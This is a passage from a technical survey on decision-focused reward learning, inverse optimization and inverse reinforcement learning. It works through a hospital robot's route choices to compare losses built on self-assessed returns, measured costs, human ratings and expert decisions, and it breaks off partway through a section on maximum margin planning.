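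Papers on learned rewards often assume that the true reward cannot be observed. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) defines the ground-truth reward as unobservable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models it as a random variable because it expresses a designer's preferences, which the agent does not know. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, call the observability of reward a "convenient fiction" of the reinforcement learning literature. They point out that a domain's dynamics are often fairly stable, whereas rewards vary with the user.

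### Scoring a reward model by itself

The obvious substitute for the missing R_true is the best available estimate of it, R̂. The loss then becomes

V(d(P, R̂); P, R̂) − V(d(P, R̂); P, R̂) = 0.

The planner chooses d(P, R̂) to maximize return under R̂, so its regret under R̂ is zero by definition. This holds for every R̂, including one that is constant or has the wrong sign. The gradient of the loss is therefore zero everywhere, and training on it cannot change R̂.

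Training on an ordinary decision loss can keep only the planned policy's return. When the reward is learned, this leaves the self-assessed return V(d(P, R̂); P, R̂), which varies with R̂ but not in a useful way. Multiplying every reward by k > 1 multiplies this return by k without changing the policy. So if any reward model has a positive self-assessed return, training can raise the score without limit by scaling up the rewards.

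Limiting the scale of the rewards doesn't fix this. If every reward must lie between 0 and 1, the self-assessed return is highest when the model assigns 1 to every action in every state, and under that model all policies are equally good.

The three hospital routes show both failures. Scores here are penalties, so a lower self-assessed score looks better. The true weights are 1 per minute and 4 per disturbance.

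| Learned weights | Route chosen | Self-assessed cost | Self-assessed regret | True cost | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| (1, 9) | A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| (1, 2.9) | C | 9.9 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| (0.1, 0.29) | C | 0.99 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | B | 4 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| (0, 0) | any | 0 | 0 | 10 to 16 | 0 to 6 |

If all the weights are zero, the self-assessed cost is a perfect 0, and the robot may take any route. Fixing the weight for minutes at 1 prevents this, but the self-assessed cost is then lowest, at 4, when the disturbance weight is 0. With these weights, the robot takes route B, the worst of the three. If training can also make the disturbance weight negative, so that disturbing patients counts as a benefit, the predicted cost of route B falls without limit.

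The loss fails because a self-assessed score depends only on P and R̂. Two hospitals with identical corridors and opposite priorities would therefore get the same training objective and the same "best" reward model. If both require non-negative weights that add up to 5, the self-assessed cost is lowest at (0, 5), where route A costs nothing. Route A happens to be the right route for the hospital with true weights (1, 4). In a hospital with true weights (4, 1), route A costs 40 and route B costs 19, so the regret is 21.

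A log of what actually happened prevents this circularity for environment models. A reward model needs a comparable record that depends on R_true. A second learned reward helps only if it was trained on such a record.

### When someone does measure the reward

Regan and Boutilier make an exception to their "convenient fiction" claim for settings with simple, objectively definable performance criteria. Many practical problems fit this exception, so the claim that true rewards are never observed is too strong.

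*Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback* (Benslimane, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a notation for what a learner observes. A decision w has cost c · w, and the learner observes v = H(w)c, where H(w) is a known matrix that depends on the decision. With full feedback, H(w) is the identity and the learner sees the whole cost vector. With semi-bandit feedback, it sees the cost of each component it chose, such as the time on each road along a route. With bandit feedback, it sees only the total, c · w. The only requirement is that a known vector e(w) recovers the total cost from the observation, which means H(w)ᵀe(w) = w.

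Full feedback, as with the navigation company's travel times, is the standard setting for decision-focused learning, and a decision loss can train a reward model there just as it can train any other predictor.

Often, though, the data include a measurement only for the decision that was taken. Tan and Frazier (2024) give the example of online advertising in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Black-Box Predict-then-Optimize*. A website can record whether a visitor clicked on the ad it showed, but not whether they would have clicked on a different one. The SPO loss needs the cost of every alternative, so it doesn't apply directly.

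They consider two actions, 0 and 1, in a context x that describes the visitor. (They write w for the context.) If f(a, x) is the true reward of action a, the regret of a model f̂ is |f(1, x) − f(0, x)| when the model ranks the two actions wrongly, and zero otherwise. Their loss, Empirical Soft Regret, makes two substitutions:

- It replaces the missing reward with the reward recorded for the most similar visitor who got the other action.
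- It replaces the yes-or-no test of the ranking with a smooth curve, whose steepness is set by a constant k.

For example, suppose one visitor clicked on article 1 and a similar visitor did not click on article 0. The difference in reward is 1. With k = 25, a model that rates article 1 higher by 0.2 has a loss of 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.007. A model that rates it lower by 0.2 has a loss of about 0.993. This loss does not require the model to predict how often people click in general, but squared error does. Tan and Frazier show how this can be a problem for a small model. Adding an amount that depends only on the visitor to every reward does not change the best action, but a small model fitted by squared error may use its capacity to predict that amount.

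The loss was tested on a medical benchmark and on news recommendations. The medical benchmark describes 747 children, some of whom received specialist home visits, and simulates the outcome of the choice not made, so the true regret can be computed. Over 1,000 repetitions, the 95% interval for regret was 0.35 to 0.43 with the new loss, 1.02 to 1.36 for a model trained with squared error, and 0.70 to 0.97 for the best of the standard methods for estimating treatment effects.

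The news data came from Yahoo, which in May 2009 showed visitors articles picked at random and recorded their clicks. To score a policy, Tan and Frazier averaged the clicks over the visits where the article shown was the one the policy would have chosen. The interval for the click rate was 4.11% to 4.45% with the new loss and 3.72% to 4.04% with squared error. A decision loss therefore improved on squared error for a reward model, even though nobody had seen the full reward function.

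The theory behind it covers a narrower setting than the experiments. The proof that regret approaches the best achievable assumes perfectly paired data, with the rewards of both actions recorded in the same context, which is again full feedback. It also treats the reward as a fixed function of action and context, whereas clicks can vary for the same action and context. At click rates near 4%, more than nine in ten pairs would have no click for either action and contribute nothing to the loss.

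When costs are linear, one total per decision can be enough to estimate the cost of decisions nobody made. In *Contextual Linear Optimization with Bandit Feedback*, Hu, Kallus and colleagues (2024) start from travel data that list only the length of each whole trip. They estimate the average cost of each road from these totals and then score any route, including routes nobody drove. This requires that past decisions did not depend on causes of the cost that are missing from the data, such as an accident that led drivers to avoid a road. Past decisions must also have varied enough to cover every direction in which a new decision could differ.

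The hospital example illustrates the second condition. Suppose someone told the robot's operators the true total penalty after each run. Route A takes 10 minutes and disturbs nobody, so a total of 10 means that each minute adds 1. Route C takes 7 minutes and disturbs one patient, so a total of 11 means that the disturbance adds 4. The operators could work out the whole objective from these two totals. If the robot had only ever taken route A, they could not have learned the weight on disturbances, however many totals they received.

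Benslimane and colleagues don't even need to recover the cost vector. Their learner draws a predicted cost vector ĉ from a distribution p_θ(ĉ | x), where x again describes the situation, takes the decision that is best for ĉ, and observes the total cost y. It then uses

y · ∇_θ log p_θ(ĉ | x)

as its estimate of the gradient. Descending along it makes predictions that led to expensive decisions less likely relative to the others. On average, the estimate equals the true gradient of the expected cost, though single estimates are noisy, so Benslimane and colleagues mix in a second gradient based on estimated costs. With only totals to learn from, the combined method had lower average regret than the contextual-bandit methods they compared it with on all four of their test problems.

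So a decision loss can work without the true reward function if its values at the decisions taken are known. It fails when no such values are available at all, which is the case when the reward is a person's valuation. For example, when a patient is disturbed, nothing measures how bad the disturbance was. In the notation above, H(w) is then zero for every decision w, so no vector e(w) can satisfy H(w)ᵀe(w) = w unless w is zero.

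The operators could judge the robot by minutes alone, which are easy to measure. This means using the weights (1, 0), and a model trained perfectly on that objective would send the robot down route B.

### Do ratings count as measurements?

The operators could also ask a nurse to rate each route from 0 to 10. Like a bill, the rating gives each decision a number, and some methods treat it as a bill. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) includes a version that fits a reward model to ratings by regression, on the grounds that ratings can carry scalar meaning.

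Suppose the nurse gives route A a 9, route C an 8 and route B a 3. If ratings fall in proportion to true cost, the cost gap between C and B is five times the gap between A and C. If each minute has a weight of 1, only a disturbance weight of 4 produces that ratio, so the ratings recover the true objective. But a milder nurse with the same values might give route B a 5 and rate the others the same. The ratio would then be 3 and the inferred weight 6. The robot would still take route A, but the estimated regret of route C would rise from 1 to 3.

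A rating measures value only if equal steps on its scale stand for equal differences in value. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that ordinary rating scales fail this condition, since a 1 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times worse than a 5 out of 5. They instead asked people how much they would pay to replace one chatbot reply with another, and collected over 25,000 such judgments from five annotators. Replacing a reply that consisted only of the error message "#NAME?" with a full answer got a value of 6.34, while replacing an adequate definition of "nuclear family" with a slightly better one got 0.13.

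Amounts of money are evenly spaced, but the method assumes that value is linear in money, and the annotators stated amounts without paying them. To make answers comparable across annotators, Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's answers by that person's standard deviation. A model trained on the stated amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on which reply people preferred. This is good evidence that the amounts are not just noise, but it doesn't establish that they measure the annotators' values, since the test compares stated amounts with other stated amounts.

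*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses only the order of the ratings. It trains the reward model so that behaviours with higher ratings get higher predicted returns. If the ratings contain no errors and the model class contains the person's true reward, the solutions of its loss are exactly the reward functions that agree with that order. For the three routes, the order A, C, B is compatible with every disturbance weight above 3. The order is enough to choose route A, but the regret of route C could be any positive number, so a decision loss has no definite value.

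Kharyal and colleagues had eight people rate clips of simulated robots and choose how many rating levels to use. The participants chose between 4 and 12 levels and often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns under the simulator's own reward. Agents trained on these ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated, error-free ratings. But the researchers had to measure performance with the simulator's reward, which may not be what the participants valued.

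People's ratings may also fail to preserve the order of their preferences. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate chatbot replies from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose between pairs of the same replies. The two methods disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons. This figure overstates how often people reversed themselves, because it includes cases where only one method gave a tie. Disagreement was also more common when the replies were close in quality. Still, a reward model trained on the ratings would learn something different from one trained on the choices.

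In sequential tasks, it is also unclear what a rating refers to. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) notes that using feedback directly as reward assumes that it rates the current decision in isolation. Regan and Boutilier warn that people may instead rate a state by the good states it leads to, and so confuse immediate reward with long-term value. A planner that then adds up the ratings along a path would count the same benefit several times.

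MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that ratings also depend on what the learner did before. They asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain cells, by rating its actions on a slider from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same acceptable but indirect route. The first step of that route got an average rating of 9.8 from people whose dog had behaved badly, −18.3 from those whose dog had behaved acceptably and −10.8 from those whose dog had behaved well.

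No fixed reward function can assign three values to the same action in the same state. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's current behaviour. Advantages are useful for improving a policy step by step, but they are not the R_true that the decision loss requires.

Ratings are evidence about the true reward, and the strength of that evidence depends on a model of the person who gives them. Designers know how a bill relates to the cost, but they have to assume how a rating relates to the true reward. An error in that assumption directly affects the decision loss.

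### Costs without optimal decisions

A decision loss can do without some of its usual ingredients. Nguyen, Gust and Le (2026), in *PolyStepOR*, train models using only the realised costs of decisions. The method needs neither the best decision for each training example nor any derivative of the planner. It repeats four steps:

1. Shift the model's parameters slightly in several directions, which gives a set of nearby models called probes.
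2. Solve the decision problem with each probe's predictions.
3. Compute the true cost C of the resulting decisions, averaged over a batch of examples.
4. Weight each direction in proportion to exp(−C/ε), where ε controls how strongly cheaper directions count, and move along the weighted average.

When the robot model's disturbance weight is 2.9, the regret is flat and ordinary gradient descent is stuck. A probe at 2.7 leads to route C, with a true cost of 11, and a probe at 3.1 leads to route A, with a true cost of 10. With ε = 1, the upward direction gets a weight of 0.73 and the downward one 0.27, so the disturbance weight rises. Probes at 2.85 and 2.95 would both lead to route C, so they wouldn't show which way to change the disturbance weight.

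Subtracting the best route's cost, 10, from both numbers multiplies both exponentials by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalised. Training on costs therefore produces the same sequence of models as training on regret, as long as the random draws and settings are the same.

The same procedure moves the disturbance weight in the wrong direction if it scores each probe by the cost it predicts for its chosen route instead of the true cost. The probe at 2.7 predicts a cost of 9.7 and the probe at 3.1 predicts 10, so the procedure lowers the weight.

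Nguyen and colleagues compared their method with established ones, most of which learn from optimal decisions. In a portfolio problem, its average regret was 0.00016, against 0.00026 for SPO+. In knapsack and scheduling problems it did not differ significantly from the best competitor, and in shortest-path problems it did worse, especially when the model described the costs poorly. Optimal decisions thus seem unnecessary for learning in many problems, but doing without them requires solving the decision problem many more times.

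The method needs true costs because it has to evaluate decisions that nobody has taken. It therefore requires either the true parameters of each training example or a simulator.

The largest application of PolyStepOR divides cities into delivery districts. Finding the best division of a single area with 60 units can take about 400 days on one processor core, whereas calculating the cost of a proposed division takes much less time. PolyStepOR learns from these costs, while DistrictNet, an earlier method, learns from optimal divisions of small cities and does not include their costs in its loss. On 35 test problems, the average cost was 554.0 for PolyStepOR and 557.7 for DistrictNet, a difference that was not statistically significant.

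A model can therefore learn about as much from good decisions as from costs. This matters when the objective is hidden, because a learner can then observe at most the decisions, without their costs. However, DistrictNet's examples came from a solver that had the costs. The hospital robot's examples would have to come from someone who already knows how to weigh a disturbed patient against a minute's delay, and who acts on that knowledge.

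## Can observed decisions replace the unobserved objective?

Suppose an experienced nurse chooses among the same three routes as the delivery robot and always takes the one with the lowest true cost. Nobody has written down how the nurse weighs disturbing a patient against losing a minute, but the robot's operators can log the routes the nurse takes. Inverse optimization infers an objective from such decisions, on the assumption that they are optimal or nearly optimal for it. *Decomposition and Adaptive Sampling for Data-Driven Inverse Linear Optimization* (Gupta and Zhang, 2020) traces the idea to Burton and Toint, who in 1992 used the routes road users take to infer the travel costs they perceive. A more recent application is Amazon's Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, which aimed to reproduce delivery drivers' route preferences.

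A decision contains much less information than a cost vector, because the costs are enough to compute the best decision, but the best decision only narrows the costs down to a cone. In *Maximum Optimality Margin*, Sun, Liu and Li (2023) therefore call learning from decisions much harder than learning from recorded costs.

### Three losses

Write w_E for the expert's decision and ŵ for the decision that is best under the learned costs ĉ. Three losses compare them:

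- The decision error is the distance between the two decisions, for example ‖ŵ − w_E‖².
- The suboptimality loss is ĉ · w_E − ĉ · ŵ, the extra cost of the expert's decision according to the learned costs.
- The estimate loss is c · ŵ − c · w_E, the extra cost of the learned decision according to the true costs.

If the expert's decision is optimal, the estimate loss equals the regret, or SPO loss, from the earlier sections. The operators can compute the decision error and the suboptimality loss from their log, but not the estimate loss, because it contains c. *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions* (Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou, 2025) notes that this loss cannot be computed in most practical cases.

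The table shows all three for the hospital, where the true weights are (1, 4) and the nurse takes route A.

| Learned weights | Route chosen | Decision error | Suboptimality loss | Regret | Suboptimality loss + regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 2.9) | C | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| (1, 1) | B | 45 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| (0.1, 0.29) | C | 10 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 |
| (0, 0) | any | 0 to 45 | 0 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 6 |

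The decision error is a poor measure of regret. It depends on whether the log records minutes or seconds, and it penalises differences between decisions that have the same true cost. For example, a fourth route with 6 minutes and one disturbance would have a true cost of 10, the same as route A, so taking it would cause no regret, but its decision error would be 17. Tan, Terekhov and Delong (2020) point out in *Learning Linear Programs from Optimal Decisions* that if several decisions are optimal under the learned costs, the decision error also depends on which one the solver returns. The suboptimality loss is the same for all of them, and it is convex in ĉ, which makes it easy to minimise.

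But the suboptimality loss measures how far the nurse's decisions fall short under the robot's weights. The operators want the regret, which measures how far the robot's decisions fall short under the nurse's weights. With weights (1, 2.9), the loss is a tenth of the regret.

### An identity that links them

Adding the suboptimality loss and the estimate loss gives

(ĉ · w_E − ĉ · ŵ) + (c · ŵ − c · w_E) = (ĉ − c) · (w_E − ŵ).

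The first bracket is never negative, because ŵ minimizes the objective under ĉ. If the expert is optimal, the second is never negative either, because w_E then minimizes the objective under c. So keeping the right side small also keeps the regret small.

For the weights (1, 2.9), the costs differ by (0, −1.1) and the decisions by (3, −1), so the right side is 1.1, the sum of 0.1 and 1. The right side is Liu's upper bound on regret from the first section. By the identity, this bound exceeds the regret by exactly the suboptimality loss.

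The right side still contains c, so nobody can compute it for a single decision. Over many decisions, however, a learner can bound its sum. Bärmann, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization*, do this with online gradient descent. (They write for an expert who maximises, so the signs here are reversed.) Each round has four steps:

1. The learner sees which decisions are available.
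2. It picks ŵ, the best of them under its current costs ĉ.
3. It sees the expert's decision w_E.
4. It replaces ĉ with ĉ − η(w_E − ŵ), where η is a step size, and moves the result to the nearest point in a set F of permitted cost vectors.

The update increases the penalty on whatever the learner used more than the expert did, and reduces the penalty on whatever the learner used less.

A standard theorem about online gradient descent says that, for any fixed vector u in F, the sum of (ĉ − u) · (w_E − ŵ) over T rounds grows no faster than √T. The theorem covers every u in F at once. The true cost vector is one of them, so the bound holds for it even though the learner doesn't know which one it is. With u = c, the sum is the right side of the identity. Bärmann and colleagues conclude that the average regret over T rounds is at most

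3LK / (2√T),

where L is the largest distance between two permitted cost vectors and K is the largest distance between two available decisions. The average suboptimality loss obeys the same bound.

In the hospital example, the weight for minutes stays at 1 and the step size is a constant 0.2. When the disturbance weight is 2.9, the robot takes route C, which disturbs one more patient than the nurse's route A. The update raises the weight by 0.2 × 1 to 3.1, and the robot switches to A.

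A robot that starts with a disturbance weight of 0.1 first takes route B three times. Each time, it disturbs three more patients than the nurse does, so the weight rises by 0.6. When the weight reaches 1.9, the robot switches to route C, where six smaller updates raise the weight to 3.1. These nine mistakes have a total regret of 18 + 6 = 24. The robot then agrees with the nurse on every run, so its average regret is 0.24 after 100 runs and keeps falling. This happens without the robot learning the true weight of 4 or the operators needing to know it.

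The guarantee allows much more regret than this example shows. If the disturbance weight can lie anywhere between 0 and 5, then L is 5, K is about 6.7, and the bound on the average regret is about 50/√T, which is 5 after 100 runs and 0.5 after 10,000. The bound is loose because it also covers the worst case, in which an adversary chooses a new set of routes for every run.

Later work has tightened this regret bound. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, gave an efficient method whose total regret grows only with the logarithm of T. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, removed the dependence on T, bounding the total by a constant multiple of d, the number of components in the cost vector. Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*,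 reduced the bound to a constant multiple of √d when costs and decisions have length at most 1. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (2026) achieves the same rate without randomness and with far less computation.

No learner can improve on √d by more than a constant factor. The proof uses a series of decisions that each involve a different component of the objective. The learner can't tell from earlier decisions whether the next component is good or bad, so it has to guess and is wrong half the time.

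These results concern regret, so the learner may still differ from the expert in ways that add almost no regret. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) shows that when decisions consist of whole numbers and there is always a single best decision, the learner also makes only finitely many mistakes.

Bärmann and colleagues tested their method on simulated customers who each bought the bundle with the highest total utility within their budget, from 1,000 goods. The average of the identity's right side fell from 0.20 after 10 customers to 0.03 after 100 and below 0.01 after 1,000, but the distance between the learned and true utilities levelled off at about 0.1. When the learner stopped updating after 100 customers, the bundles chosen using its last estimate were still about as good for the remaining 900 as those chosen using the true utilities. The simulated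 customers never made a mistake, as the guarantee requires.

The identity requires only that costs be linear in some description of the decision. A policy's feature counts can replace minutes and disturbances, so the argument extends to inverse reinforcement learning.

### One method for recorded costs and recorded decisions

Sun and colleagues' method, maximum optimality margin, trains on decisions alone. If the data contain costs instead, it first uses them to find the best decision for each training problem, then ignores them. It can therefore learn from either a navigation company's travel times or a nurse's routes.

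The method uses a test for optimality from linear programming. Every option that a decision leaves unused has a reduced cost, the amount by which the total cost would rise for each unit of that option brought into use. Provided the program has a single best solution and no degenerate corners, a decision is optimal exactly when none of its reduced costs is negative. Maximum optimality margin asks for more than this. Under the learned costs, each unused option should have a reduced cost of at least 1, and the training loss adds up the shortfalls. With a linear model ĉ = Θx, where x again holds the features, training minimises

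(λ/2) ‖Θ‖² + the average total shortfall.

The first term, whose strength λ the user sets, stops the model from meeting the margin just by scaling up all its predictions. The whole problem is a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve.

When the nurse takes route A, the reduced cost of route C is v − 3 and that of route B is 3v − 6, where v is the learned disturbance weight. At v = 2.9 these are −0.1 and 2.7, so only route C falls short of the required margin of 1, by 1.1. The shortfall reaches zero at v = 4. This matches the true weight only by coincidence, since with a margin of 2 the shortfall would reach zero at v = 5.

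A comparison with SPO+ shows what the missing costs would have contributed. The SPO+ loss from the first section can be rewritten as the largest value, over all feasible decisions, of

(true regret of the decision) − 2 × (its learned cost − the learned cost of the best decision).

SPO+ thus requires a wider margin against alternatives with larger true regrets. Deleting those regrets from the loss leaves twice the suboptimality loss, which requires no margin. Maximum optimality margin replaces the true regrets with 1, because someone who sees only decisions cannot tell a terrible alternative from a nearly optimal one.

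Sun and colleagues tested maximum optimality margin on shortest paths through a 5 × 5 grid with 40 roads. Road costs were polynomial functions of the features, with degrees from 1 to 6, and every model was linear except a random forest. Each of 30 trials had 1,000 training and 1,000 test examples. SPO+, least squares, ridge regression and the random forest were given all the road costs in training, whereas maximum optimality margin was given only the best routes. Linear regression did best when the costs were linear. Maximum optimality margin was slightly ahead at degree 2 and had the lowest regret at degrees 4 and 6.

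Sun and colleagues explain that high-degree polynomials produce a few enormous costs, which strongly influence the regression fit even though the best route avoids those roads. In another test, they multiplied all the costs by a constant whenever one feature was above 0.5, which leaves every best route unchanged. Linear regression got worse, while SPO+ and maximum optimality margin were stable.

The best routes in these data came from a solver that had the exact costs, as did DistrictNet's examples in the previous section. The experiments are therefore good evidence that perfect decisions are enough to train on, but not that people's decisions would be.

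The theory is also weaker for regret than for the losses the operators can compute. If some linear model meets every margin, the probability that the learned decision differs from the best one falls as 1/√T, where T is the number of training examples. If no linear model does, the training loss still bounds the suboptimality loss, but Sun and colleagues have no corresponding bound on regret and conjecture that one would need stronger assumptions.

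### The zero objective

All-zero weights, which gave a perfect self-assessed score in the previous section, also give a suboptimality loss of zero for any log. Shrinking the weights lowers the loss too, as the table shows for (1, 2.9) and (0.1, 0.29). The log rules out most wrong directions for the weights, but it does not rule out all-zero weights.

Minimising the suboptimality loss over a whole data set therefore requires normalising the weights. The operators could fix the weight for minutes at 1 if they are sure that minutes matter, or require the weights to add up to 1 if all of them are non-negative. Gupta and Zhang note that researchers commonly fix the length of the cost vector instead, but this makes the problem non-convex. Maximum optimality margin needs no such rule, because zero weights miss both of the hospital's margins and have a loss of 2.

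It is less clear whether online gradient descent also needs one. Sun and colleagues found that it drew the model's parameters towards zero when F included zero. Yet the guarantee of Bärmann and colleagues holds for any bounded convex F that contains the true costs, whether or not F includes zero. For example, suppose a robot with weights (0, 0) happens to take route C and sees the nurse take A. The next update raises its disturbance weight to 0.2. If negative weights are not allowed, its new weights are (0, 0.2), and it takes A. The results probably differ because the guarantee assumes that some permitted model explains all the expert's decisions. When costs depend on features in a way the model cannot express, there may be no such model, and zero can be the best compromise.

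### Experts who make mistakes

Suppose the nurse shares the operators' values but always takes route C out of habit. A robot that already has the true weights (1, 4) takes route A. Its suboptimality loss is 11 − 10 = 1, because the nurse's route is worse than route A under the robot's weights, and its estimate loss is 10 − 11 = −1, because the robot does better than the nurse. The identity still holds, with both sides equal to zero, but the negative term means that the right side no longer bounds either the suboptimality loss or the regret by itself. Training then makes the robot worse, because each update lowers the disturbance weight by 0.2 until it reaches 3 or just below and the robot switches to route C.

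Sakaue and colleagues give an extreme case: if the expert does the same uninformative thing in every round, the learner can find out nothing about the objective, and its regret may grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They therefore measure the learner against what the expert actually did. Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search*, has the sharpest result of this kind. Let D be the total value that the expert loses through mistakes. When the true objective has length at most 1, the learner's total shortfall relative to the expert is at most a multiple of

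√d + d^(1/4) · √D.

If the expert loses a little in every round, D grows in proportion to T and its square root grows more slowly, so on average the learner ends up no worse than the expert. The learner's regret relative to the best decisions is its shortfall against the expert plus D. In the hospital, D grows by 1 with every run the nurse makes down route C, and the robot's regret grows with it. The robot can learn from a log of decisions to do as well as the nurse, but it is not guaranteed to do better.

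The expert doesn't have to be optimal if the learner only needs corrections. Cai and colleagues' bound also holds relative to the expert's decisions whenever each is at least as good as the learner's own. A nurse who sees the robot take route B and suggests C is helping, even though A would be better still. If some suggestions are worse than the robot's own choices, they add at most a multiple of the total shortfall to the regret of the method in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*.

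Occasional slips cause a different problem. If the nurse takes route A 99 times and C once, the suboptimality loss is zero only at a disturbance weight of 3, where A and C are equally good. At that weight, the robot has no reason to prefer A, even though the nurse nearly always takes it. Gupta and Zhang describe a general form of this effect, in which noise can shrink the set of admissible cost vectors to a single ray perpendicular to one face of the feasible region.

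Their remedy is to collect several observations of the same situation and assume that one corner of the feasible region is the true best decision. They first choose the corners closest to the observations, then infer the costs. For this log, the procedure would discard the single C and return every weight of at least 3. It works for random slips, but averaging cannot remove the error if a nurse takes route C every time.

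### What decisions leave open

Even a perfect expert's decisions don't reveal the true weights. If the nurse always takes route A, every disturbance weight of 3 or more explains the log equally well. Gupta and Zhang prove that, for linear programs, the cost vectors consistent with a set of decisions form a cone, the intersection of one cone for each observation. From this cone they pick the vector closest to a reference, which represents what the analyst believed beforehand. With a reference of (1, 5), the estimate would be (1, 5). The choice makes no difference on these three routes, but it may in another building.

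Some components of the objective may never affect the observed decisions. Bärmann and colleagues give an example in which only the second of two quantities matters, but the first is zero for every available decision. A learner can then put almost all the weight on the first quantity and still choose perfectly. Similarly, if no route in a hospital passed a patient's room, a learner could not tell from the nurse's walks how much disturbances matter.

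The expert may also have known of constraints that the learner doesn't. A nurse who avoids the ward may care about sleeping patients or may lack the key to the door, and the log would be the same either way. Tan and colleagues learn costs and constraints together. Their method solves each learned program, compares the solution with the observed decision and differentiates through the solver to adjust the parameters. It also requires every observed decision to be feasible in the learned program, because otherwise a model could score well even if the expert's decision violated its constraints. The method recovered suitable programs for synthetic problems and for shipping several goods through a network at minimum cost. Ren and colleagues, unlike most of the field, treat the objective as known and learn only the constraints. Neither method removes the ambiguity when the objective and constraints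 are both unknown and the log is short.

More varied decisions narrow the range. Suppose that in another wing the nurse can take 10 minutes and disturb nobody, or take 5 minutes and disturb one patient, and chooses the shorter route. The disturbance weight can then be at most 5. Together with the earlier log, this choice puts the weight between 3 and 5, and the regret of taking route C instead of A between 0 and 2. These limits still depend on the operators' decision to count a minute as 1.

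## Is inverse reinforcement learning already decision-focused reward learning?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour in an MDP. It extends inverse optimization from single decisions, such as a nurse's choice of route, to policies whose actions affect what can happen next. IRL is useful because people can often do a task well without being able to write down what doing it well means. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) use the example of highway driving, which requires weighing speed, lane, distance to other cars and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng can drive competently but doubt that they could state the right weights.

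Most IRL methods judge a reward model by the behaviour it leads to, which sounds like decision-focused learning. A decision loss computed from recorded costs passes three tests, and the same tests can be put to IRL:

1. Training passes through planning. The learner works out how an agent would behave under the current reward and uses the result to correct the reward.
2. The loss compares behaviour, not reward parameters.
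3. A low loss guarantees low regret under the true reward.

### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward in state s is w* · φ(s), a weighted sum of features φ. The absolute values of the weights w* add up to at most 1. The expected return of a policy π is then w* · μ(π), where μ(π) is the vector of the policy's discounted feature counts. The learner is given the features and the transition probabilities but not w*, and it estimates the expert's feature counts μ_E from demonstrations.

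The aim is a policy whose feature counts lie within a distance ε of the expert's. Any such policy has nearly the same return as the expert, because

|w* · μ(π) − w* · μ_E| = |w* · (μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w*‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The equality holds because the return is linear in the weights. The next step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. The last step holds because a vector is never longer than the sum of its components' absolute values, so w* has length at most 1. The argument works for every linear reward of bounded weight, so the learner can use it without knowing the true reward. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give a variant in which each weight may be as large as 1, if the absolute differences in feature counts add up to at most ε.

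The algorithm alternates between guessing a reward and planning with it:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature counts.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for these weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

The learner then picks a policy from the list at random at the start of each run, with the probabilities that bring the average feature counts closest to the expert's.

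In the hospital, the features are minutes and disturbances, and a nurse who takes route A has feature counts (10, 0). Suppose the algorithm starts with route B, which has (4, 3). The margin is widest in the direction of the nurse's counts minus route B's, (6, −3). Apart from scale, the guessed reward therefore adds 6 for every minute and subtracts 3 for every disturbance. Route A scores 60 under this reward, C scores 39 and B scores 15. The robot takes route A, matching the nurse exactly, and the algorithm stops. The robot behaves perfectly here, but the reward has the wrong sign for minutes and would give a pointless detour a higher score in a larger building. Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee depends on matching feature counts, not on recovering the true reward.

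The guarantee can require a lot of data. With k features, a failure probability of δ and a discount factor of γ, a sufficient number of demonstrations is

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ).

For 64 features, an error of one tenth of the largest possible return, and 95% confidence, this comes to about 100,000. If the true reward is only approximately linear in the features, the possible shortfall also grows in proportion to the largest approximation error.

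The inequality compares the learner with the expert rather than the best policy, so the learner's regret is at most the expert's regret plus ε. It also holds in the other direction, so a policy that matches the expert cannot outperform the expert by more than ε. If the nurse always takes route C, a robot that matches the nurse's feature counts has a regret of 1. Abbeel and Ng also offer an alternative to mixing, in which the designer examines the policies on the list and picks an acceptable one. The chosen policy could outperform the expert, but only because the designer's judgement has replaced the true reward.

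### Margins for departing from the teacher

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, learn cost maps for outdoor robots from example paths. Write ĉ for the learned costs, y for a path and y_E for the teacher's path. In its simplest form, the loss for one example is

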